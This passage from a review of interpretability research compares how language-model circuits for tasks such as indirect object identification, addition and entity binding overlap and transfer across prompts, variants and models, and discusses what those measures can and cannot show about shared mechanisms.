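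Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks share from those in only one task's circuit, and removed each set alone. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. Removing addition's exclusive components, however, eliminated 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of its accuracy on the other tasks. Component circuits can therefore isolate something specific to a task, but they did so for only one of the six tasks in this study.

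### Why neurons vary from prompt to prompt

Reuse could be as low as 3.9 per cent because many neurons respond to particular content. This is a more ordinary explanation than the model having a different procedure for almost every prompt. Two prompts could go through the same steps with different names or numbers and still use different neurons, much as two sums in the adding machine can differ only in the value of the carry.

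An extra experiment on Gemma-2-2B gives this some support. Li and Subramani replaced neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will have a clearer meaning than a single neuron. The results were close to those for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons in this model, while reuse of components stayed above 90 per cent on every task.

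For IOI, 256 features recurred in at least half of the prompts, but the model still answered every prompt correctly without them. When Li and Subramani instead removed each prompt's own top 10 per cent of features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

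Low reuse at a fine grain is therefore poor evidence that a task category lumps different routines together. IOI prompts could still fall into groups with different circuits, though. To tell a change of routine from a change of content, a researcher has to look at which prompts have similar circuits and why, and averaging over all prompts discards that information.

### Two methods applied to one task

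For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The lower overlap within a task comes from the methods, since the task and model were the same. For example, EAP-IG circuits contain more MLP blocks, and RelP circuits contain more attention heads in most of the models.

This makes both high and low overlap weaker evidence. A method that tends to select the same kind of component everywhere will produce high overlap between any two tasks. Low overlap is just as hard to interpret if two reasonable methods can disagree this much about a single task. Overlap figures from studies that used different methods also cannot be compared directly, because they do not measure the same quantity.

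Comparisons within one method are safer. EAP-IG's general bias toward MLP blocks affects the overlap between two random halves of one group as much as it affects the overlap between groups, so the first is a useful baseline for the second. A pattern is also more reliable if it appears under more than one method. The table shows that the contrast between components and neurons does, although the methods disagree about which parts belong in the circuits.

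### How many computations is addition?

To count computations, a researcher has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) shows how much the count depends on that decision. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks, one for each ordered pair of number lengths from one to eight digits, so 12345678 + 9 and 9 + 12345678 belong to different subtasks. For each subtask, Sun estimated how much every edge in Gemma-2-2B matters to the answer.

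Sun kept the scores for all the edges, which he calls a "soft circuit", rather than cutting the list down to a fixed circuit. He compared subtasks by the rank correlation of their scores. A correlation of 1 means two subtasks rank the edges in the same order of importance, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. This avoids choosing how many edges to keep, but it requires a threshold for treating two soft circuits as equivalent.

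At a threshold of 0.4, the 64 subtasks formed a single group. At 0.6, they formed about five: sums of two numbers with the same length, sums of numbers whose lengths differed by one digit, sums with a longer first number, sums with a longer second number, and sums whose second number had a single digit. As the threshold approached 1, the number of groups rose to 64, because no two subtasks had identical soft circuits. Whether "addition" counts as one computation, about five or 64 therefore depends on the threshold.

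The answer of 64 groups is weak evidence, because noise alone would stop two sets of tens of thousands of scores from matching perfectly. The answer of five is better supported but not very stable. About 80 per cent of the groups appear as the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.79, so a researcher who set it slightly above 0.6 would report more than five. Sun checked the groups with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data on a flat map and does not use the threshold. The groups were separate on the map, though t-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

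The groups also match differences in the model's behaviour, which is a better reason to take them seriously. In some cases, accuracy changed by more than 20 per cent when the longer number moved from first place to second, although the order should hardly matter to a model with a general method for addition. Accuracy fell smoothly within a group as the numbers got longer and changed more sharply between groups. Five groups are therefore more useful than one or 64 for predicting where the model will make mistakes.

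Sun's metric concerns the next token, which here is the start of the answer. When the problem is an eight-digit number plus a one-digit number, the start of the answer comes almost entirely from the first number. When the order is reversed, it comes from the second. Part of the difference between the circuits may therefore be in which position the model takes the digits from, and the model may add the same way in both cases.

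A single circuit for a task is not always desirable. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions with and without brackets. In expressions that contain only "not", brackets never change the answer, but the model had different soft circuits for the two forms and its accuracy fell by 40 per cent when he added brackets. In expressions that contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so it makes sense for a model that handles them correctly to process the two forms differently.

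Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, faced the same counting problem with whole tasks. As part of a study of model compression, they grouped 22 tasks in nine models by how far each attention head's activity departed from its average across tasks. A standard measure of how cleanly data divide into clusters peaked sharply at two groups, formal puzzles and everything else, with a weaker plateau near five. They report five because that was the finest division that stayed stable in all nine models. Tasks tended to group by what they require more than by name. For instance, identifying the language of a text joined the formal puzzles in seven models. The groups are based only on activity, and a head can be active without affecting the answer.

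### When overlap and transfer disagree

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested broader task categories. Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network distinct from the regions for reasoning and knowledge, and the paper examines whether language models have a similar division. Its five "formal" tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word. Its five "functional" tasks require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation, and include IOI, Colored Objects and naming a country's capital. In each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest set of edges that reached 85 per cent faithfulness.

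If the formal tasks shared one mechanism, their circuits should overlap much more with one another than with the functional circuits. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. These values are low but well above chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2 per cent of the edges would overlap by only about 0.01. Some overlap above this level is expected, however, because every circuit contained every MLP block. When the team excluded the edges common to all tasks, the median fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so this "MLP backbone" does not account for all of the overlap.

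Differences in circuit size also limit how high these overlap figures can be. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71 per cent of the model's edges on average, and the circuit for Colored Objects contained 3.00 per cent. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard overlap would be only about 0.24 (0.71 / 3.00). When researchers fix faithfulness and let circuit size vary, some pairs of tasks will have low overlap however much their mechanisms have in common.

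Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Across the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them well, the formal tasks separated from the functional ones, which had not happened when they clustered by edge overlap. The separation was clearer when they repeated the transfer tests with circuits of whole components or neurons.

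Hanna and colleagues regard transfer, or how well one task's circuit works on another task, as a valid test of similarity because it reflects how much each component matters, though leaving out components that work against the right answer can inflate it. They found that a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a ninth of the model's behaviour on another, so these tasks seem to have loosely related mechanisms rather than a single shared one.

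When Hanna and colleagues counted components instead of edges, most pairs of tasks still had low overlap. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 with the same scoring method. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and they also built circuits differently. Hanna and colleagues enlarged each circuit until it was faithful enough, which took about a quarter of the components on average, while Li and Subramani started from a fixed tenth and took a majority vote across prompts. It isn't clear which difference matters most, and neither result shows how much language models in general reuse their components.

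Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks whose relations are known exactly. They trained a small model with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, then learned a mask that picks out the neurons each operation needs. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. Three operations had higher overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42: reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end. Yet the circuit for reversing solved only 1 per cent of the swapping problems and none of the moving problems.

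Transfer can also work in only one direction. The circuit for repeating a string, which turns "A B" into "A B A B", copied strings correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the circuit for copying solved none of the repetition problems. It makes sense that a circuit for repeating would also be able to copy, but not the reverse. Jaccard overlap gives one number for the pair, so it cannot show which circuit can perform the other task.

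Mondorf and colleagues also combined the circuits for repeating and reversing a string by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. They tested the result on "echo", which writes a string and adds its last symbol again. The combined circuit solved 78 per cent of echo problems, while the repeating circuit alone solved 6 per cent and the reversing circuit alone solved none. But the combined circuit reversed strings correctly only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the reversing circuit, although it contained every neuron of that circuit.

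Part of that loss may come from the ablation, because the team set the neurons outside the combined circuit to their average values on repetition problems. Even so, the effect of a set of parts depends on what else is active. Mondorf and colleagues see some modularity in the result, but it also means that one cannot determine what a model can do just by combining the labels of its circuits.

### The same parts in different roles

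Some studies find more overlap within a task than between tasks, as one would expect if task categories matched units of computation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines attention heads that it calls lexical task heads. On average, 73 per cent of these heads for a given task were the same in two styles of prompt, while unrelated tasks often had different ones. The shared heads also produced the same outputs in both styles. This is more informative than the number of shared heads, because a head shared by different tasks may produce different outputs for each.

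A shared answer format can create overlap too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads selected on a symbolic task also have effects on a version in ordinary language. Both versions require a yes or no, so the result could come from a shared way of weighing evidence or from shared machinery for answering yes or no. Li and Subramani's results are similarly ambiguous. Under RelP, the circuits for the multiple-choice colour questions overlapped with those for the ARC science questions by 0.46 to 0.86, and the most obvious similarity between these tasks is that the answer is a letter.

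In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts and the heads fixed and changed only the task. Their prompts list which of three links between made-up names are present, then ask about one of the links. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they altered early activations so that a model told to read fact 1 behaved as if it had been told to read fact 2. Both models switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. The two heads they tracked most closely switched from responding mainly to fact 1 to responding mainly to fact 2. A count of shared heads would not show this change, because the overlap would be 1 both before and after.

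One could still call that a single computation, "read fact n", with a different value of n. That description fits another of their comparisons less well. Under one instruction, the model had to determine whether a particular link was present, and under the other, whether two links together formed a path. The team perturbed an early head by the same small amount under each instruction and measured the effect on later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the effect on one later head more than doubled between the two instructions, and the effect on another changed sign.

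These effects pass through everything between the heads, so they do not show that any single edge changed. The heads are also a small part of the mechanism. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored either of the two tracked heads in Gemma and Qwen to its original output, they undid less than 2 per cent of the change in the answer. Still, if the same head can respond to different facts and have different effects later on, finding it in two circuits does not show that it does the same job in both.

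The opposite mistake is also possible because two different soft circuits can carry out the same procedure, as in the adding machine with two identical column adders. Sun acknowledges this but accepts it because he thinks a model with duplicate routines is less likely to generalise, so the duplication itself matters for his purpose.

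## Indirect object identification traced prompt by prompt

Researchers can test whether a task's prompts fall into groups by tracing a circuit for each prompt and comparing the circuits. Indirect object identification (IOI) suits this test because all its prompts follow one simple rule and its main attention heads are well known.

### How ACC++ builds a circuit for one prompt

Franco and colleagues traced their circuits with ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), a method that explains why attention heads attend where they do. Each time a head attends, it moves information from a source position to a destination position. For example, at the end of an IOI prompt, a name-mover head's source is the correct name and its destination is the final "to".

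The head computes a score for each possible source from the residual streams at the two positions. This calculation splits exactly into separate channels, of which each head in GPT-2 small has 64:

score = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

Here x is the stream at the destination, y is the stream at the source, uₖ and vₖ are a matched pair of directions, and σₖ is the strength of channel k. A channel raises the score when x contains uₖ and y contains vₖ. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so a source's weight depends on how its score compares with the scores of the other positions.

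ACC++ works backwards from the answer:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right name. For each attention head among them, find the sources to which it gives a high weight.
2. Split the stream at the destination into the contributions of earlier components, then split each contribution by channel. One component writing in one channel is a candidate signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight.
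4. Remove candidates one at a time, starting with the highest score, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit. Do the same for the source.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals, and continue until no attention decisions are left to explain.

For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. At the end of a 15-token prompt, that is 2.5 / 15, or 0.17. Suppose a head gives the name "Kelly" a weight of 0.60. Removing the strongest candidate lowers this to 0.38, and also removing the second lowers it to 0.21. Removing the third lowers it to 0.12, which is below the threshold, so the circuit gains three edges.

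ACC++ traces a circuit from a single run of the model on a single prompt. It uses no counterfactual prompt, so the researcher cannot change the task by choosing a different one. The circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small had 154 edges on average. ACC++ does not trace back through MLP blocks, so if an MLP block writes a signal that an attention head depends on, the circuit includes the signal but not what caused the block to write it.

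### Different groups in different models

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings. Some wordings differ only slightly, such as "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station". They traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly and described each circuit as a set of edges, each paired with the channel it uses. They then measured the Jaccard distance between circuits (1 minus the overlap) and grouped the circuits by repeatedly merging the closest clusters.

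In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order (ABBA and BABA), with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller clusters that matched the wordings, with little division by name order. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separated somewhat by name order, but several clusters mixed both orders and wordings. The clustering method used neither name order nor wording as input, so the clean match with name order in GPT-2 small is unlikely to be a coincidence.

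If the IOI label groups different computations together, it does not group the same ones in every model. Splitting "IOI" into "ABBA" and "BABA" based on the GPT-2 result would make the categories more accurate for GPT-2 but not for Pythia.

The clusters also depend on how a circuit is described. They were least distinct when Franco and colleagues described circuits only by their components, clearer when the team compared edges, and clearest when it added the channels. Because Jaccard distance counts every signal equally, two clusters can differ in ways that hardly affect the model's answer.

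Franco and colleagues compared a typical Pythia circuit for "working at" prompts with one for "commuting to" prompts. Most signals matched almost one to one, in the same heads. One difference was that head 4.5 (layer 4, head 5, counting from zero) also acted on the final "to" in the "commuting to" prompt. That prompt contains "to" twice, and the team suggests that the model needs an extra step to distinguish the two. If so, the model finds the right name by the same procedure in both clusters, with one added step for "commuting to".

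### One prompt of each order

The division in GPT-2 appears more substantial. To examine it, Franco and colleagues chose the most typical circuit from each cluster, the one with the smallest average distance to the others.

The BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the team labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads in the original IOI circuit, writes a matching signal at the final "to". Because the two signals match, head 9.9, a name mover, attends from "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output.

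The ABBA prompt was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Head 9.9 again copies the right name, "Justin", but that name comes first in the pair, so a signal for the second item cannot identify it. The head instead receives signals with more general labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

Franco and colleagues also compared the signals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for signals in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the two prompts was negative at the destination side of head 9.9 and close to zero at the source side. By contrast, head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both prompts. Head 9.9 does receive some common information, because the same five MLP blocks mark the right answer as a proper noun in both orders, which makes the head attend to it more.

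An earlier paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar difference using other tools. It traced one prompt of each order through GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoder features. The two circuits involved the same attention heads but completely different features. The model represented "Mary" as a "consecutive entity" (a name that follows "and") in the BABA prompt, and as a "center entity" (a person or thing likely to be the main topic) in the ABBA prompt.

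The two studies agree fairly well about BABA prompts, since the name after "and" is also the second item in the pair. They agree less about ABBA prompts, where one describes general structure and the other the topic. The evidence that the two orders differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for how the model finds the name in ABBA prompts.

The descriptions are uncertain partly because language models wrote them. In the main evaluation by Franco and colleagues, one model read the 40 text excerpts that scored highest for a signal and wrote a short description. Another model judged whether the description fitted 20 of those excerpts and 20 random ones. The descriptions distinguished the two sets, according to a statistical test, for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia and 31 per cent in Gemma. For GPT-2, the median accuracy of these judgements was 0.70, compared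 with 0.5 for guessing.

The descriptions for the Jack and Justin prompts came from a stronger model, and the team did not evaluate them this way. The excerpts behind the "second item" label for the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 come mostly from computer code and formulas, such as "a2" after "a1" or "y" after "x". These fit the label but are very different from names in a sentence. The clusters and cosine similarities don't depend on the labels, so the evidence for a division by name order would remain even if every label were wrong.

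### One computation or two?

IOI in GPT-2 is one computation if we judge by the input-output rule, since the model gives the name that appears once, whichever order the names come in. It is close to one if we judge by components, because the main heads recur and comparing components alone separates the orders less well. The case for two computations is stronger if we compare edges and strongest if we compare signals, though the two orders share some signals, as head 5.9 shows.

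Whether the model uses the same algorithm for both name orders depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. Wang and colleagues' version, discarding the repeated name and outputting the other, describes both orders. If the algorithm must also specify how the model locates the remaining name, the model seems to use a different one for each prompt.

One could still argue that the model performs a single computation at the finer level, always transmitting the position of the right name, which is "first" in ABBA prompts and "second" in BABA prompts. Wang and colleagues' name-swapping experiment fits this reading, since signals from one order pushed the model toward the wrong name in the other. The negative similarity at head 9.9 also fits, since it could come from a single signal whose sign distinguishes "first" from "second".

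Other results fit a change of sign alone less well. Such a change should reverse the matching signal at the source too, but that signal's similarity was near zero. The sets used for clustering also record only which channels a circuit uses, not the sign or size of the signals they carry. A change of value alone would therefore tend to leave the two circuits alike, yet the clustering separated them cleanly. Two partly different routes are the more likely explanation, though comparing traces cannot settle this. An interchange intervention on the signals that reach head 9.9 would test it more directly.

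### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also compared circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. They used 800 prompts, covering four wordings and both name orders in each language. Mostly the same heads and MLP blocks were active in every language. When the team also compared signals, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Gemma-2 2B also used mostly the same components across languages, but its circuits grouped by language rather than name order.

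The grouping by language is weaker evidence of separate computations than the grouping by order. A French prompt contains different words from its English translation, so some signals would differ even if the model followed the same steps. Swapping two names changes only the order of the words. Name order divides the circuits in mGPT across four languages, as it does in GPT-2 in English, and this result is more informative than the grouping by language.

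Circuits for more closely related languages were also more alike. In mGPT, the average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with the difference in their syntax and at 0.88 with their distance in the language family tree. The figures for Gemma were 0.80 and 0.84. But four languages give only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. Three of the four are Romance languages, so much of the correlation could come from the contrast between English and the rest.

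### Evidence for one flexible circuit

Other studies have found that the IOI circuit covers a wide range of prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) scores each edge separately at each position in the sentence. Most automated methods add up an edge's scores across positions, so an edge that helps at one word and hurts at another can seem unimportant because its scores cancel. In GPT-2 small, this cancellation changed 17 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges for IOI, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 4 per cent.

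Haklay and colleagues combined prompts of different lengths by matching words according to role, such as "indirect object" or "second mention of the subject". One list of roles covered all 15 of the original IOI wordings. The resulting circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. This is consistent with the clustering result that wording matters little in GPT-2.

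Haklay and colleagues put ABBA and BABA prompts in separate datasets because their method requires the roles to appear in the same sequence in every prompt. They based their main results on ABBA, so the study does not show that one circuit covers both name orders. The separation is also not evidence that the model treats the orders differently, since the method required it.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts on which the original recipe should fail. DoubleIO prompts mention the right name twice, for example by including "Mary was happy" in a prompt where John gives Mary a drink. Both names are now repeated, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the right name for GPT-2 small,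 the original circuit, and new circuits found on the changed prompts.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit | Edges in new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on both kinds of changed prompt, with faithfulness scores of 1.29 and 2.59. Nainani and colleagues found that the ablation produced this result, so it is not good evidence that the circuit generalises well. The original circuit has paths to the heads that detect repetition from the second "John", but not from a second "Mary", because ordinary IOI prompts do not contain one. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, and the circuit suppresses only "John".

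The attention patterns confirm this. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The circuit therefore gets the right answer in a different way from the full model. Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 hacking, after the usual abbreviation for the second mention of the subject.

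The new circuits are better evidence for a shared mechanism. Nainani and colleagues found them using Wang and colleagues' path-patching method. Both contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original circuit, plus ten edges for each extra mention of "Mary". The edge overlap is therefore 0.92 (110/120) for DoubleIO and 0.85 (110/130) for TripleIO. The added edges let the model detect that "Mary" is repeated and partly suppress her name, which helps explain why the model favors it less strongly. On this evidence, the model applies the same mechanism to every repeated name, and the published description of the algorithm was too simple.

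The new circuits recover about 77 per cent of the model's preference, compared with 90 per cent for the original circuit on ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found that even on some ordinary prompts, including some with romantic contexts, the original circuit's output was very different from the model's.

Nainani and colleagues found that name order also matters on the changed DoubleIO prompts, where both the full model and the new circuit favored the right name more strongly when it came first. They linked this to head 2.2, a previous-token head that attends mainly to whichever name appears first. The overlap of 0.92 measures which heads and connections matter, not what the signals between them contain, so it is compatible with the division that Franco and colleagues found.

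## Experiments that mix tasks or move a circuit between variants

Comparing traced circuits can show that two prompts depend on different edges, but not whether the circuit for one prompt could also work on the other. Testing this requires controlling which prompts go into circuit discovery, then running the resulting circuit on different prompts. Rai and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In one, they combined two tasks in a single dataset to see what circuit discovery would return. In the other, they varied the wording or difficulty of the prompts within each task and tested whether a circuit from one version worked on another.

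They used four tasks:

- IOI
- entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model says what one of the boxes contains
- addition, such as "10 + 50 ="
- sequence completion, where a series of names repeats and the model supplies the next one

The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only Llama was accurate enough to include on all four tasks.

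### Two tasks in one dataset

For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues built three datasets of 600 prompts, one for each task and one split evenly between the two. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each dataset, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama.

| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
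|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit performs poorly on the other task. The addition circuit scores −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than the score with every edge ablated. Judged by transfer, the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the mixed circuit does as well on addition as the addition circuit, and slightly better on entity binding than the entity-binding circuit, though that 0.10 gap could easily come from the choice of test prompts.

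The mixed circuit can do both tasks because nearly all its edges are also in the single-task circuits: 28 per cent are in both, 15 per cent are only in the addition circuit, and 55 per cent are only in the entity-binding circuit. The other 2 per cent are in neither. Circuit discovery had merged two circuits rather than finding a more general mechanism behind the two tasks.

The same thing happened with other task pairs. In GPT-2, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. Patching GPT-2's edges one at a time, which avoids the approximations in EAP-IG, gave the same pattern.

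With the cruder EAP method, however, merging occurred in seven of nine combinations. One exception was addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

If a researcher had grouped the addition and entity-binding prompts under a single label, such as "questions with one-word answers", they could have reported a faithful circuit for the task. The EAP-IG circuit's two scores average 0.81, just above the usual threshold of 0.80. High faithfulness shows that a circuit has enough parts for the prompts in the test set, but those prompts may not all depend on the same parts. A high score therefore cannot establish that the label corresponds to one mechanism.

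### What averaging keeps and what it drops

The proportion of each task in the mixture affects which edges end up in the circuit. In a hypothetical example, tasks A and B share one important edge, and each has two of its own. Two other edges help a little on every prompt. The circuit consists of the five edges with the highest average scores.

| Edge | Score on A | Score on B | Average, 50% A and 50% B | Average, 90% A and 10% B |
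|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| B1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Minor 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Minor 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With equal numbers of A and B prompts, the circuit keeps the shared edge and all four task-specific edges, so it includes both mechanisms. With nine A prompts for every B prompt, the two minor edges replace B1 and B2, even though B1 matters as much to task B as A1 does to task A.

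The usual test would not detect the loss. If the second circuit recovers all of the model's behaviour on A and none of it on B, its faithfulness on a test set with the same 90/10 mixture is about 0.9. Both circuits would therefore pass, even though the first contains two mechanisms and the second contains only one of them.

Rai and colleagues also varied the proportions in their real mixtures, in steps of 10 per cent. In GPT-2, IOI prompts had to make up 40 per cent of a mixture with sequence completion before the mixed circuit did as well on IOI as the dedicated circuit. In Llama, mixed circuits did about as well as dedicated ones across most of the range. One reason may be that a circuit with 5 per cent of Llama's roughly one million edges still has about 50,000, which is ample room for a less common mechanism. Researchers who look for very small circuits are more likely to lose such a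 mechanism.

### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

For the second experiment, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks: seven for IOI, 17 for entity binding, five for addition and three for sequence completion. Each variant keeps the task's input-output rule and changes something else. An IOI prompt might involve three people instead of two, or use the labels "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. An entity-binding prompt might list two to eight objects, or ask about a different position in a list of eight. The team compared only pairs of variants that differ in one respect, for a total of 136 pairs across the three models.

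To test whether the circuit for variant i transfers to variant j, they calculated

shortfall = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

where f is faithfulness. They counted the transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than a noise floor. To set the floor, they resampled each variant's test prompts many times and recorded how much its own circuit's score moved. The median floor was 0.056.

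| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for about three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion circuits transferred every time in all three models, and addition circuits came close. Every addition circuit recovered at least 0.90 of the model's behaviour on every variant it was tested on, and the largest shortfalls were about 0.03. These two task labels corresponded well to circuits, though over a narrow range of variants.

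The worst failure involved the position of an object in a list of eight. When Qwen has to name the eighth object, faithfulness falls from 0.93 with the circuit for that position to 0.27 with the circuit for the first position. The first-position circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on the other seven positions, so Qwen seems to handle the last position differently. This fits other evidence that models retrieve listed items by more than one mechanism. The eighth-position circuit scores at least 0.86 at every position.

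Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence that one label can cover different mechanisms. Three of the seven are the same pair, IOI with names and IOI with lettered people, in each of the three models. In GPT-2, the names circuit scored 0.56 on lettered prompts, compared with 0.83 for the lettered circuit. On prompts with names, the lettered circuit scored 0.60 and the names circuit 0.73. The circuits possibly differ because lettered prompts end with the word "Person", which has already appeared before each letter. The model could look up what followed that word earlier, which it cannot do with ordinary names.

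Some of the seven transfers failed only narrowly. In Qwen, the eighth-position circuit scored 0.92 on fourth-position prompts, compared with 0.98 for the fourth-position circuit, and this shortfall exceeded the noise floor by less than 0.01. Even the worst of the seven scored 0.39, far above the addition circuit's −0.17 on entity binding. The mechanisms for these variants probably differ in part, but less than those for two unrelated tasks.

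Results are much clearer when the mechanisms are separate. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall one from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of the models, removing attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but not recall, and removing MLP blocks from those layers did the reverse. The team therefore knew before looking for circuits that these models used separate procedures for copying and recall.

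Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between repeated runs, but circuits moved to a different rule chose the right answer only 58 per cent of the time, when guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50. The team also measured how much the edges specific to one rule helped with the other, as a share of how much they helped with their own. This share was −0.06, compared with 0.81 or more when the team changed only how common the words in a prompt were. Transfer tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

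### Why so many transfers work in only one direction

Rai and colleagues suggest that transfer may work in only one direction because one variant's mechanism contains the other's, or because the two are different mechanisms that share some parts. Containment is plausible when one variant needs an extra step. For example, Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuit for IOI prompts that repeat the correct name reuses all the components of the original circuit and only adds edges. The circuit with the added edges should also work on ordinary prompts, but the original should not work fully on prompts that repeat the name.

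The experiment by Rai and colleagues allows a check, because their "filler" variant of IOI also mentions the right name twice. The results in Llama match what containment predicts. On ordinary prompts, the filler circuit scores 0.92 and the ordinary circuit scores 0.90. On filler prompts, the filler circuit scores 0.98 and the ordinary circuit scores 0.83.

The direction is reversed in GPT-2, where the evidence for containment came from. The ordinary circuit scores 0.61 on filler prompts, compared with 0.56 for the filler circuit, but the filler circuit scores only 0.55 on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary circuit. The ordinary circuit's success on filler prompts could be partly due to the effect Nainani and colleagues identified, in which ablation hides the repetition of the right name, but that would not explain why the filler circuit does badly on ordinary prompts.

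A simpler explanation is that GPT-2's filler circuit is weak. It performs almost equally well on its own prompts (0.56) and ordinary ones (0.55), but fails the transfer test because the circuit it is compared with scores higher. If circuits differed only in overall quality, every pair with a large enough difference would show one-way transfer, because the better circuit would pass on both variants and the worse one would fail on the other's prompts.

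This accounts for at least some of the 86 one-way pairs. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of three objects scores only 0.41 on its own prompts. It transfers to none of the six other list lengths, but the circuits for all six transfer to three-object lists. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations on examples of a task and add back later to make the model perform it. Across six models, a vector's accuracy on its original prompt template correlated with its accuracy on other templates at 0.80 to 0.93.

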